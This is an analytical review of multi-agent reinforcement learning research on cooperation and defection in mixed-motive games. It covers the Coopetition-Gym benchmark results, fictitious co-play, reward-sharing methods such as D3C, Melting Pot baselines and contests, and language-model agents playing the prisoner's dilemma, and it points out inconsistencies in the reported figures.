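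Numerical divergence is unlikely to explain FCP's scores. Pant and Yu recorded a full history for 8,683 training runs, and 99.2% of those runs contained only finite values. They trace most of the exceptions to four algorithms other than FCP.

### Problems with the averages

Each group average weights every game equally, although the scale of returns differs greatly between games. This has a large effect on ISAC's average in the collective-action group.

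| Game | ISAC's average return |
|---|---|
| ApacheProject | 5,539,736 |
| CoalitionFormation | 424,560 |
| PublicGoods | 183,372 |
| LoyaltyTeam | 124,120 |
| TeamProduction | 90,548 |

ApacheProject accounts for 87% of the total. An algorithm that matched ISAC there and earned nothing in the other four games would average about 1,108,000 and rank third. FCP's fourth place therefore reflects its performance in ApacheProject and is almost no evidence of whether it cooperated in the other four.

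The ranking in this group is also unfair to MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG, three of FCP's competitors. All their runs in ApacheProject diverged under the standard reward, and Pant and Yu excluded those runs from the averages. Their scores of 132,000 to 152,000 therefore come only from the four games with lower returns. ISAC would average about 206,000 in the same four games, so the real gap is much smaller than the one in the table.

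The published equations for team production raise a further problem. If n players each exert an effort aᵢ of up to 50, each one's basic payoff is

(1/n) × 25 × (a₁ + … + aₙ)^0.7 − aᵢ.

A player stops adding effort when one more unit would return less than 1. With four players, that point is reached when (25 × 0.7/4) × S^(−0.3) = 1, where S is the team's total effort, so S ≈ 137, or about 34 per player. Pant and Yu report a free-riding level of 3.53 per player, but their formula for each player's effort gives 137, which is the total for the team.

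The difference determines how serious the dilemma is. The next table applies the published equations, including the loyalty bonus, to a team of four in which everyone behaves alike. The last column compares the study's own results with its estimate of the joint optimum.

| Behaviour | Payoff per player per step | Share of the maximum | Share in the study's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effort, 50 each | 384 | 100% | 100% |
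| Free-riding level from the equations, 34 each | 257 | 67% | 6% |
| Free-riding level as printed, 3.53 each | 38 | 10% | 6% |
| Random effort, 25 on average | 187 | 49% | 4% |

The printed value comes closer to the study's result for free-riding, so the software may have used it. If the equations are right, free-riding does much less damage than the study suggests. The result for random play is harder to explain, because random effort should earn about half of the maximum under these equations but earned 4% in the experiments. The individual games may include large penalties that the general equations leave out. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, random play and free-riding are poor baselines for judging FCP's result in this group.

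Other figures in the study conflict. Pant and Yu report that ISAC earned 0.6% to 1.3% more than the best constant policy in every collective-action game. The best constant policy's returns in those five games average about 1,260,000, but the table of group averages lists that average as 1,295,000, which is higher than ISAC's. They also give ApacheProject five players in one place and six in another, and PlatformEcosystem five and two.

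The trust-game results for LOLA, the learning-aware method of Foerster and colleagues, are also odd. Their average (41,160) and standard deviation (22,002) are exactly the same as those of REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm that does not consider how its partners learn. Either someone copied a row by mistake or the learning-aware part of the program had no effect in those games. This is another reason not to assume that an algorithm in the benchmark works like the published method of the same name.

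None of these errors directly concerns FCP's scores in the interdependence and trust games, which conflict with the early summary, but they make small differences in rank hard to trust. The rankings also lack an independent check, because Pant and Yu designed the theory, games, software and tests. Pant and Yu have released the code and training data, which would allow another group to check the results.

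### Why the two accounts may differ

Self-play did poorly in both accounts. In the May study, self-play PPO ranked 17th out of 18 in both the interdependence and trust groups, the two that the early experiments covered. Only the result for FCP changed, from a catastrophic failure to 8th and 11th place. Several differences between the experiments could explain this change, but Pant and Yu have not tested any of them separately.

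Pant and Yu do not say in the early summary which reward the agents learned from. The standard reward in the May rankings includes part of the other players' payoffs, so the agents in the early summary had less reason to cooperate if they learned only from their own payoffs.

The early tests covered 20 algorithms and the later ones 16, so the software evidently changed, and the implementation of FCP may have changed too. The trust rules may also have changed. In the documentation, a violation does lasting damage to a player's reputation, which limits how far trust can recover. In an example from Coopetition-Gym's *Trust Dynamics*, one violation reduces trust from 0.50 to 0.30 and prevents it from rising above 0.60 again. The trust equation in the May study has no such limit. If the early games had the limit and the later ones did not, clumsy moves would have had longer-lasting consequences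 in the early tests.

**Training length.** Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* recommends 500,000 to 1,000,000 training steps for games like TrustDilemma, and the main runs in the May study lasted up to a million. The length of the early runs is unknown, and it can matter a great deal. When each agent learned only from its own payoff in ApacheProject, two algorithms averaged about 210,000 after 600,000 steps and about 643,000 after a million.

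**Number of runs.** The early experiments averaged 3.8 runs for each combination of algorithm and game, compared with seven to ten in the May study. Averages from so few runs can be misleading in these games. In PlatformEcosystem, the average returns of four algorithms fell by 59% to 93% when Pant and Yu added the last three seeds. For two of those algorithms, a statistical test confirmed that the runs fell into separate clusters, with returns of about 3,000 in some runs and more than 40,000 in others. FCP was not one of the four, but if each of its runs had an even chance of failing, four runs would all fail about 6% of the time in any one game. Chance could therefore distort the result for a single game but is unlikely to explain a failure across ten.

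Both sets of experiments used 100 evaluation episodes per run, so the number of episodes is not the cause. But the evaluation partners may have differed.

The May study deserves more weight because it reports returns, uses more runs and comes with data that others can check. It contradicts the claim that FCP fails catastrophically throughout these games, at least for Pant and Yu's version of it under the standard reward. But it doesn't show that FCP agents learned to cooperate, and its group averages don't rule out a collapse in individual games such as TrustDilemma.

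## Is the population to blame, or the reward and the learning algorithm?

An agent may earn little in a coopetitive game because it trained with unhelpful partners, because its reward made defection the best policy whoever its partners were, or because its learning algorithm failed to find a policy that would have earned more reward. The Coopetition-Gym rankings cannot separate these explanations, because fictitious co-play (FCP) and self-play PPO differ in their software as well as their partners. Other experiments vary the reward or the learning algorithm, and so provide more evidence about the effect of each.

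### Private, integrated and cooperative reward

Pant and Yu distinguish the payoffs that a game produces from the reward that an agent learns from. If πᵢ is player i's payoff and there are n players, they define three rewards:

- **Private:** πᵢ, the player's own payoff.
- **Integrated:** πᵢ + Σ Dᵢⱼπⱼ, the benchmark's standard reward, which adds a weighted share of each partner's payoff.
- **Cooperative:** (π₁ + … + πₙ)/n, the average payoff.

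The next table applies them to the single-round prisoner's dilemma, with the same weight D for both players.

| Player's move, partner's move | Private | Integrated | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 + 3D | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5D | 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 + D | 1 |

Defecting on a cooperator gains the player 2 points and takes 3 from the partner, so it raises the player's integrated reward only if D is below 2/3. Defecting on a defector gains the player 1 point and takes 4 from the partner, so it raises that reward only if D is below 1/4. If D is above 2/3, cooperation is dominant, so no partner pool can make defection the best response. The same is true under the cooperative reward.

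When D is between 1/4 and 2/3, the best response depends on the probability *p* that partners in the pool cooperate. Cooperation is better when *p* is less than (4D − 1)/(1 + D), which is 2/3 for D = 0.5. An agent that trains with very cooperative partners will then learn to defect, while one that trains with defectors will learn to cooperate.

Unequal weights can produce exploitation. If Samsung and Sony played this prisoner's dilemma with their weights of 0.64 and 0.86, Sony would always cooperate. Samsung's reward would be 5 for defecting and 4.92 for cooperating, so it would defect and leave Sony with nothing.

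Partner payoffs matter much less in a single round of TrustDilemma. Under the documentation's payoff formula, the equilibrium investment for two players with equal weights is

20/(1 − 0.1625(1 + D)) − 1.

This investment rises from 23 when D = 0 to only 29 when D = 1, and each player's payoff rises from 148.0 to 148.5. Both investments are still below the tutorial's threshold of 35 for cooperation. Changing the reward could still have a larger effect over a whole episode, because investments also affect trust.

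### What changing the reward did

Pant and Yu trained their 16 algorithms under all three rewards. To measure how much an algorithm's return depends on partner payoffs, they calculated

(R_integrated − R_private)/R_integrated,

where each R is the average return after training with that reward. They did this for 287 combinations of algorithm and game.

| Group of games | Median share | Middle half of results |
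|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 30.9% | 22.1–44.5% |
| Trust | 24.2% | 10.5–34.3% |
| Collective action | 59.7% | 50.1–69.9% |
| Reciprocity | 29.2% | 17.1–42.0% |

The share was negative in five combinations, all in the trust group, which means the return was lower with partner payoffs included. The most extreme case was MAPPO in TrustDilemma. MAPPO is a version of PPO that uses information about all the players during training.

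The algorithms fell into two clusters. Self-play PPO, independent PPO, independent A2C (another policy gradient method) and MAPPO had median shares below 20%. Twelve others had medians between 34% and 53%. Pant and Yu don't give a separate figure for FCP, but it isn't one of the four low scorers, so it should belong to the higher cluster. Some doubt remains because they also report a median of 58.4% for one of the twelve, which means at most eleven can be within the stated range.

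A high share does not necessarily mean that agents cooperated more. Pant and Yu do not specify whether R counts only the players' payoffs or the whole reward. If it counts the whole reward, part of the share comes from how the reward is calculated. Suppose two players each have a payoff of 100 and behave identically under both rewards. With a weight of 0.5 on the other player's payoff, each player's reward rises from 100 to 150, and the formula gives a share of 33%. With four players, the share is 60%. Pant and Yu also found that in collective-action games the share grows roughly as 1 − 1/n, which the same calculation gives for a weight of 1 and unchanged behaviour.

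On that reading, a low share also needs a different explanation. Pant and Yu conclude that the four low-scoring algorithms largely ignore partner payoffs. But in the two-player example, an agent that ignored them would have a share of 33%, and a share of 15% would mean that payoffs had fallen by more than a fifth.

Outside the interdependence group, the integrated reward includes terms for trust, loyalty or reciprocity as well as partner payoffs. The private reward leaves these terms out, so the measured share combines their effect with that of partner payoffs.

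A clearer case is MASAC, a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, in a bargaining game. Under private reward, three of its seven runs ended with returns between −14,736 and −6,223. Under integrated reward, its returns were about 24,000. Adding a share of a partner's losses to a player's own cannot produce a gain, so the agents almost certainly behaved differently under the two rewards. The learner and the game were the same, so this is good evidence that the reward alone can determine whether training succeeds.

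The reward also affects how the algorithms rank. In 11 of the 20 games, switching from private to integrated reward changed whether the top algorithm had its agents learn separately or used information about all the players. FCP's middle ranking may therefore be specific to the integrated reward, the only one for which Pant and Yu publish its average returns. Their released data cover all three rewards, so others could check this.

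### Learners without a partner pool

Independent PPO and independent A2C train a separate agent for each player, without using copies of one policy or a pool of saved partners. Neither can explain a failure that these two methods share with self-play PPO. The table gives average returns in thousands under the integrated reward, with dashes for missing figures.

| Method | Interdependence | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity |
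|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play PPO | 13.7 | 17.5 | – | 28.8 |
| Independent PPO | 13.5 | – | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Independent A2C | 14.6 | 18.2 | 245.5 | 48.9 |
| MAPPO | 37.5 | 29.0 | 89.5 | 62.1 |
| Random play | 17.6 | 32.4 | 56.8 | 42.7 |

In the interdependence games, independent PPO and A2C scored within 8% of self-play PPO, and all three did worse than random play. Low returns in these games can therefore occur without self-play or a population of past partners. FCP, which uses past partners, scored more than three times as high as any of those three methods.

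Pant and Yu describe the split as between the PPO family and the other algorithms. Not all policy gradient methods have the problem. REINFORCE, one of the simplest, averaged 30,900 in the interdependence games, more than twice independent PPO's average. A2C also beat random play in the collective-action and reciprocity games.

The software may be part of the explanation. Pant and Yu used Stable-Baselines3, a library designed for single agents, for independent PPO and A2C as well as self-play PPO, but wrote their own code for REINFORCE and MAPPO. The library cannot be the whole problem, because they also used it for ISAC, one of the strongest algorithms in the study. But it handles actions differently depending on the algorithm. By default, its PPO and A2C agents initially draw actions from a normal distribution with a mean near 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the library clips values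 outside the permitted range. Soft actor-critic, on which ISAC is based, rescales its actions to fit the range.

Unless Pant and Yu rescaled the actions, PPO and A2C agents that could invest up to 100 units would have started by investing almost nothing. If they learned too slowly to move far from that point, their returns would be low. In TrustDilemma, they would each earn 100 per round before trust has any effect, compared with about 138 for random investments. Such agents would look like defectors, but they would be investing too little even for their own interests, since a selfish player would invest 23.

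The example code in Coopetition-Gym's *Evaluation Protocol* adds to these doubts. It is meant to train independent PPO agents, but it passes the whole game to one PPO model without rescaling the actions. In that version of the game, a single action contains every player's investment, so one learner would choose for everyone. The May 2026 study may have used different code. Until someone checks, the low scores are evidence about these implementations of PPO and A2C, and only weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

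### More exploration did not help

An agent can also get stuck with a poor policy because it stops trying alternatives too early. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had set PPO's entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied, too low in zero-sum games. A low bonus could plausibly be a cause here too.

Pant and Yu tested it in a modified version of the Samsung–Sony game. Each player chose how much to invest and a level of appropriation, *p*, from 0 to 1, which determined how much of the jointly created value it tried to capture. Independent PPO had settled on *p* = 0 in most versions of this game. In one of those versions, they set the bonus to 0.005, 0.01 (the default), 0.05 and 0.20. Most runs still ended at *p* = 0 at every setting.

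The fixed action in this collapse is *p* = 0, which is less competitive than defection because the player captures nothing extra for itself.

Not appropriating was also a poor choice in the version Pant and Yu tested. Let g be the joint value, and suppose one player raises *p* from 0 to 1 while the other keeps it at 0. The first player captures an extra 0.5g, while the value left for the two to share falls by only 0.15g, so appropriation raises both that player's payoff and the pair's total. ISAC did respond to this kind of incentive. When Pant and Yu raised the share that an appropriator could capture from 0.2 to 0.4, ISAC's appropriation rose from about 0.06 to 0.42 in the games with the smallest penalty for it.

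However, the PPO agents may have had no incentive to change *p*, because if they invested nothing, there was no joint value to capture. Pant and Yu report the agents' appropriation but not their investments, so it is unclear whether the agents cooperated.

They conclude that the collapse is a structural feature of PPO under this reward. The sweep supports only the narrower claim that a low exploration bonus did not cause the collapse in this version of the game. They did not test the effect of the scale of the actions, the learning rate or the length of training.

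### Agents that learn to share rewards

The integrated reward works only if the designer chooses suitable weights. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022), in *D3C*, devised a way for agents to learn the weights during training. They motivate it with a game in which changing the partners or the learner would not help. Two players each choose a number between 0 and 1 and try to minimise a loss. Player 1's loss is

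x₁² + 1/(x₂² + κ),

and player 2's is the same with the numbers exchanged. A larger number raises a player's own loss and lowers the other's, so 0 is dominant. If κ = 0.1, both players choose 0 and lose 10, although they would lose only 1.9 each if both chose about 0.95. Learning-aware agents also end at 0, because neither player's choice affects the direction in which the other learns. In the paper's words, "The fault lies in the game, not the learning."

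The method aims to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the total loss at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium has the lowest possible total loss. Since this ratio is usually too hard to compute, each agent instead tracks whether its own results get worse as all the agents learn.

Agent i splits one unit of weight among all the players, itself included. Its weight on player j, Aᵢⱼ, determines how much of agent i's reward is added to what agent j learns from. Agent i itself therefore learns from

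A₁ᵢr₁ + A₂ᵢr₂ + … + Aₙᵢrₙ,

where r₁ to rₙ are the players' original rewards. Each player's weights add up to 1, so sharing moves reward between players without changing the total. In the reinforcement learning version, each agent adjusts its weights by trial and error:

1. It starts by keeping 99% of its reward and dividing the other 1% among the rest.
2. It makes a small random change to its weights and trains with them for a random number of steps.
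3. If its return falls during the trial, it moves its weights in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

Gemp and colleagues tested this with A2C in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins of two colours. Any coin earns the collector 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2. Agents using D3C earned nearly as much in total as agents that learned directly from the joint return, though cooperation sometimes broke down temporarily.

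In a five-player version of Clean-up, the river-cleaning game, D3C agents earned higher total and individual returns than ordinary A2C agents. When agents were trained to maximise the total return, two of them did all the cleaning, whereas D3C agents took turns.

These experiments trained the same kind of learner with and without reward sharing, and used no pool of past partners. They show that A2C, which did badly in much of Coopetition-Gym, can learn to cooperate when the reward changes. Implementation also matters. In a simplified version of Clean-up, Gemp and colleagues found that ordinary A2C nearly reached the highest possible total, although an earlier team's similar actor-critic agents had failed there.

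### When some players stay selfish

D3C relies on the other players learning from the rewards they are given. Gemp and colleagues analysed a ten-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player decides separately how to treat every other player. Each player loses 9 if all ten are selfish and 8.1 if all ten use D3C. Each D3C agent loses 8.2 when five of the players are selfish, and 8.5 when eight are. A lone D3C agent loses 9, so it gains nothing from the method.

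The D3C agents do better than the selfish players in this game because they can cooperate among themselves and refuse to cooperate with everyone else. That would be harder in Clean-up, where a clean river benefits all the players.

A selfish player could also abuse the method. Suppose that in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, player 2 assigns half of its reward to player 1 but secretly learns only from its own payoff, and so defects. If player 1 keeps 99% of its own reward, it gets 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for cooperating and 0.99 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.49 for defecting. Player 1 therefore cooperates and gets a payoff of 0, while player 2 gets 5. Player 1 can't protect itself by changing its own weights, because they affect only how much of its reward player 2 is supposed to consider. Gemp and colleagues did not test this kind of deception, but they acknowledge that D3C has no step in which an agent can refuse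 such an exchange.

Even a fully shared loss doesn't guarantee the best outcome. In a two-player example, Gemp and colleagues found that learners starting from random policies would settle on the worse of two stable outcomes three times in seven.

Sharing rewards with FCP's frozen partners would have no effect, because they no longer learn. A designer could instead use D3C in stage one, while the partners are still training. That might produce more cooperative partners, but they would still have to be conditional cooperators to be useful to the final agent.

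### The missing comparison

Pant and Yu's controlled experiment on a different failure shows how to separate the causes. In ApacheProject, all runs of MADDPG, MATD3 and M3DDPG diverged under the integrated and cooperative rewards, but only 4 of 39 diverged under the private reward. This suggested that partner payoffs were responsible. Pant and Yu then trained the three algorithms under each reward with three learning rates and five random seeds, making 135 shorter runs. All 135 diverged at the same training step, even under the private reward. The other algorithms did not diverge in that game, so the cause appeared to be how these three learn. Pant and Yu think most of the earlier private-reward runs avoided divergence because learning started later.

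They report no equivalent test of FCP's partner pool. Such a test would keep the learner, network, reward and number of training steps the same, and change only the partners. In TrustDilemma, for example, researchers could train one soft actor-critic agent with a current copy of itself, another with the final checkpoints of 32 self-play runs, a third with FCP's usual mix of early and late checkpoints, and a fourth with that mix plus some conditional cooperators. The partners in every pool should be trained with the same reward.

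The researchers would then test every agent with the same unfamiliar partners and record its investments and its return. If the agents defected after training with some pools but not others, the pool would be responsible. If they all did equally badly, the researchers could repeat the test with a different reward or learning algorithm.

The experiment would take little compute. The *Evaluation Protocol* estimates that a million PPO training steps in TrustDilemma take about 50 minutes on a modest graphics card. At that speed, 32 self-play runs of a million steps each would take about 27 hours, although soft actor-critic might be slower.

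## Does the same failure appear in other mixed-motive tests?

Outside Coopetition-Gym, agents that trained together have also learned to defect, most clearly in Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multiplayer games. Its published baselines use the same training scheme with different rewards, and every agent is then tested with agents it had not trained with. None of the baselines uses FCP, so they are evidence about training alongside other learning agents, not about training with a frozen pool of partners.

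### How Melting Pot works

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) separates the physical world of each game from the players in it. Agents can practise in that world without limit, but in the test, a "background population" of bots they have never met fills some of the seats. The researchers trained these bots in advance, often with special rewards, to behave in particular ways. For example, one bot in Clean-up, the river-cleaning game, cleans only while other players are cleaning.

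There are three main kinds of test:

- **Resident:** the agents under test outnumber the bots.
- **Visitor:** the bots outnumber the agents.
- **Universalisation:** copies of a single agent fill every seat. In a two-player game this would measure J(π, π), which FCP's objective leaves out.

The score is the average return of the agents under test. The bots' returns don't count, so an agent can score well by exploiting the bots.

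Leibo and colleagues trained one agent per seat for each of 21 games. All the agents played in every episode, in random seats, and kept learning for a billion steps. This is close to population play, and the agents had no saved copies as partners.

The researchers used three algorithms: A3C, a well-established method; V-MPO, which Strouse and colleagues also used for FCP; and OPRE, a method for games with several agents. Each had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the average reward of all the players. Pant and Yu call this average the cooperative reward.

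Random play and an "exploiter" serve as reference points for the scores. The exploiter is an A3C agent that trains directly on a test, with the test's own bots, to maximise its own return.

### Selfish agents in the social dilemmas

In Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma, eight players walk around a map collecting "cooperate" and "defect" resources. When two players interact, each one's mix of resources determines its move. Chicken works the same way, but mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. In the open version of Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in a patch once someone picks the last one. The table gives Leibo and colleagues' figures for the average return per player at the end of training, with the range across the three algorithms.

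| Game | Selfish | Prosocial | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7.1–7.3 | 18.6–22.8 | 0.9 |
| Chicken | 12.5–15.6 | 22.3–24.7 | 1.0 |
| Clean-up | 0.0 | 36.9–188.6 | 0.1 |
| Commons Harvest | 16.1–16.3 | 51.2–65.7 | 30.0 |
| Stag hunt | 26.8–29.8 | 25.4–41.6 | 1.2 |

The collapse is clearest in Commons Harvest, where the selfish agents stripped the patches and earned about half as much as agents that moved at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish agents beat random play, which is easy in a game where players must first collect resources and find a partner, but they earned less than half as much as the prosocial agents. The stag hunt shows no clear collapse, since two of the three prosocial versions earned slightly less than their selfish counterparts.

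A return of zero in Clean-up could mean free-riding or a failure to learn the game. When placed with bots that do nearly all the cleaning, selfish OPRE agents scored 331 each and selfish V-MPO agents 281, close to the prosocial agents' 291 to 380. These selfish agents evidently knew how to pick apples and had left the cleaning to others. Selfish A3C agents scored only 92 in that test, so they may have been poor pickers as well as free-riders.

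In two cooking games in the suite, no agent of any kind scored above random play in training. The players' interests largely coincide in these games, so defection does not explain the failure.

The exploiters, selfish agents trained with the test bots, help separate the effect of the partners from the effect of the reward. In one Commons Harvest test, fourteen agents share the map with two bots that overharvest. The exploiter earned 16.1, the same as ordinary selfish A3C agents that had never met the bots. In Clean-up with three free-riding bots, the exploiter earned nothing, while prosocial agents earned between 3.5 and 28.4. Training with the partners did not help a selfish learner in either test.

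Those bots never reward cooperation, however. In another Clean-up test, which includes one conditional cooperator, the exploiter earned 160, compared with 36 for selfish A3C agents that had trained only with one another. Much of this advantage may come from having trained where there were apples to collect, rather than from the partner's reciprocity, because the exploiter's lead was proportionally even larger among the bots that always clean, at 723 to 92.

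### Prosocial agents among strangers

A shared reward solved the problem in training and created another in testing. The next table shows returns in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Who plays | Selfish | Prosocial | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies of one agent | 6.9–7.2 | 18.3–21.9 | – |
| Six agents and two defecting bots | 7.0–7.4 | 6.2–6.6 | 7.8 |
| One agent and seven unconditional cooperators | 21.3–30.9 | 5.5–6.0 | 55.7 |
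| One agent and seven bots that retaliate after one defection | 24.1–32.9 | 7.9–9.1 | 36.8 |

Two defectors among eight players cut the prosocial agents' return by about two-thirds. Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents were exploitable because they had practised only with cooperators. Results from Commons Harvest support this explanation. When six greedy bots were on the map, they took the apples that prosocial agents had spared, so the prosocial agents earned 5.5 to 13.4, compared with 15.9 to 16.7 for selfish agents.

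Exploitation can't be the whole explanation, though, since the prosocial agents did just as badly among unconditional cooperators. Another possible cause is the rule that removes one player for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps after each interaction. The game removes the player who earned less or, if the two earned the same, the one who did not start the interaction. An agent that learns from the group's average reward has little reason to care which player is removed. This indifference doesn't lower the average when the agent plays with others like itself, but among strangers it may spend much of the episode off the map, which would be poor generalisation rather than exploitation by defectors.

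The last row of the table seems to count against the idea that conditional cooperators make cooperation more rewarding than defection. With bots that retaliate, selfish agents earned about three to four times as much as prosocial ones. These bots deter defection less than a tit-for-tat partner in a two-player game does, because a visitor can defect on one bot and then move to another that hasn't yet turned against it. The comparison also doesn't prove that defection was the best response, because the prosocial agents did so badly with every kind of stranger. Leibo and colleagues write that the best plan is probably to cooperate until near the end and then defect.

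Melting Pot's baselines failed in two separate ways. Selfish learners ended up defecting while training together, and changing their reward prevented this. Agents that learned to cooperate under the changed reward then did badly with new partners. More varied training partners might have prevented this second failure, but the experiments did not test that.

### Later contests

The 2021 scores don't show what newer agents can do. In a 2023 contest, teams trained or wrote agents for four of the games: the prisoner's dilemma, Clean-up, a berry-planting game and a game about territory. Twenty-three teams reached the final evaluation on 51 new tests, and eight of them beat the best earlier baseline (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*).

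The winning team wrote rules for each game by hand instead of using a learned policy. These included ways for its agents to recognise one another. In a statistical analysis of eight entries, the winner had the lowest estimated ability in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, its agents preferred red resources, which represent defection according to another team's description.

High scores often came at the bots' expense. In one recording of the territory game, two agents from the same team killed the only bot and then shared the land peacefully. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the results in *Beyond the high score*, estimating each entry's abilities from its scores on tests with different social demands. The top entries were more likely to do well in tests that required no prosocial ability, while some lower-ranked entries were better cooperators. So beating the baseline in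 this contest is weak evidence that a team solved the problem of defection.

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes some teams' experiments with training partners. MeltingTeam found that plain self-play worked in some games but usually "lacked stability and generalizability". It then added ready-made bots from the public tests as partners, but dropped them because they slowed training without helping significantly. In Clean-up, however, Team rookie found that adding a selfish bot improved its agents' performance.

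A third team, Tess-v1, ran into a problem that FCP's untrained partners might address. It rewarded agents for planting red berries and for attacking anyone who planted another colour. In self-play everyone soon planted red, so the agents had no one to attack and forgot how valuable attacking was. The team replaced most of the partners with agents that acted at random and so kept planting other colours. This preserved the skill of dealing with deviants, but not necessarily cooperation. None of the three teams published a controlled comparison, so their reports are leads that still need testing.

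Trivedi and colleagues concluded that Melting Pot "remains an unsolved problem", with room for improvement in the vast majority of tests.

### Bidirectional distillation

In *Bidirectional Distillation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing variety without storing a pool. Their method gives each learning agent a second network that serves as a substitute partner. In each training round, the program replaces some randomly chosen players with their substitutes. The substitutes change in two alternating phases.

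1. In forward distillation, each substitute learns to imitate its agent. It updates only at intervals, so it lags behind and resembles a recent past version.
2. In reverse distillation, the program pushes each substitute away from its agent's behaviour, which creates partners unlike any the group has produced.

Both phases use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the agent takes action a with probability π(a) and the substitute does so with probability ρ(a), the divergence is

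Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)).

The forward phase reduces this divergence and the reverse phase increases it. For an agent that cooperates 90% of the time, the divergence is 0 if the substitute does the same, about 0.37 if it cooperates half the time, and about 1.76 if it cooperates only 10% of the time. The reverse phase would therefore give a cooperative group practice with defectors, which Melting Pot's prosocial agents lacked. It would also give a group of defectors partners who cooperate more, but the formula does not favour partners who reciprocate.

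Feng and colleagues tested the method on five Melting Pot games. Three are social dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the coin-collecting game Coins. The other two are a mining game and Pure Coordination, where players earn a reward only if they choose the same colour. The baselines included MAPPO, whose agents train only with one another's current policies; a population-based form of self-play; and RPM, which reuses past policies as partners. RPM is the closest of these to FCP, which was not among the baselines.

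Each game had five tests. In each test, the best of the six methods scored 1 and the worst scored 0. The table averages the five scores and leaves out one method, which randomises part of the network and came last in nearly every test.

| Game | MAPPO | OPRE | Population self-play | RPM | Bidirectional distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
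| Mining | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Bidirectional distillation came first in 22 of the 25 tests. Among the baselines, population self-play and RPM beat MAPPO in Pure Coordination, where everyone wants to match. They did about as well as MAPPO in the prisoner's dilemma and worse in the mining game, Chicken and Coins. These results fit the theory that a best response to past partners is most useful when interests coincide.

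The scores are scaled so that the gap between the best and worst methods is always 1, however small the original gap, so we can't tell from them how large any of these differences are. Feng and colleagues also don't report variation between runs. Above all, the scores count only the returns of the agents under test, and in the prisoner's dilemma an agent can get a high return by exploiting cooperative bots. The results are evidence of better generalisation to new partners, in social dilemmas as well as coordination games, but not of more cooperation.

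The researchers removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, but only in Pure Coordination. Performance there fell sharply without the substitutes and was also poor when the substitutes only imitated their agents. It is unknown whether the reverse phase is equally important in a social dilemma.

### Language-model agents

Two studies examine how agents built on existing large language models play similar games. Neither uses FCP or trains agents in a population.

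The organisers of the Melting Pot contest followed it in 2024 with one based on Concordia, a simulator in which players act and talk in ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, so teams could change only the surrounding program, such as its memory and how it presented information to the model.

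The five settings included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. As in Melting Pot, agents met unfamiliar players, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as visitors. Most tests rewarded an agent for finding opportunities for mutual gain, and a few included uncooperative players to check whether the agent could adapt.

The average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a "rational agent" the organisers used as a baseline. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in tests that called for abilities such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

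Here the agents mainly failed to generalise. Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher in the development tests than in the final ones, which suggests that the teams had tailored them to familiar situations. Smith and colleagues also found that agents made selfish decisions, but agents got distracted and lost track of their goals too, and the model's output sometimes made no sense. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent defected. The contest offers population training little beyond a method of testing, and its results describe one small model from 2024.

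Defection is much easier to see in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026), in which four models played 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the earlier examples. When the models had to give only a move, with no reasoning, the three larger ones (32 to 72 billion parameters) always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion, cooperated with its copy in about 2% of rounds.

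Every pairing of a larger model with the 8B model ended in mutual defection. The researchers measured the distance between the players' overall behaviour and the equilibrium. If the players cooperate in shares c₁ and c₂ of the rounds, that distance is

√(2c₁² + 2c₂²),

which is 2 for full cooperation and 0 for constant defection. The mixed pairs averaged between 0.07 and 0.09, so the larger model cooperated in about three of the 50 rounds at most.

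The larger models still cooperated fully with other partners, so the 8B model's defection did not spread beyond the pair, although Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe it as contagious. The 8B model did not exploit the larger models for long either. If its partner cooperated for three rounds and then stopped, it earned 3 × 5 + 47 = 62 points, far fewer than the 150 each player gets from constant cooperation. Defecting was the larger models' best available reply to a persistent defector. Cooperation collapsed because the 8B model defected against partners that would have cooperated.

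The models did not learn between games, so the study can't show what training in a mixed population would do. It does show that a test with copies can miss conditional cooperation, because three models that looked like unconditional cooperators in that test stopped cooperating when a partner defected. Such models, used as frozen partners in a training pool, could give a new agent a reason to cooperate.

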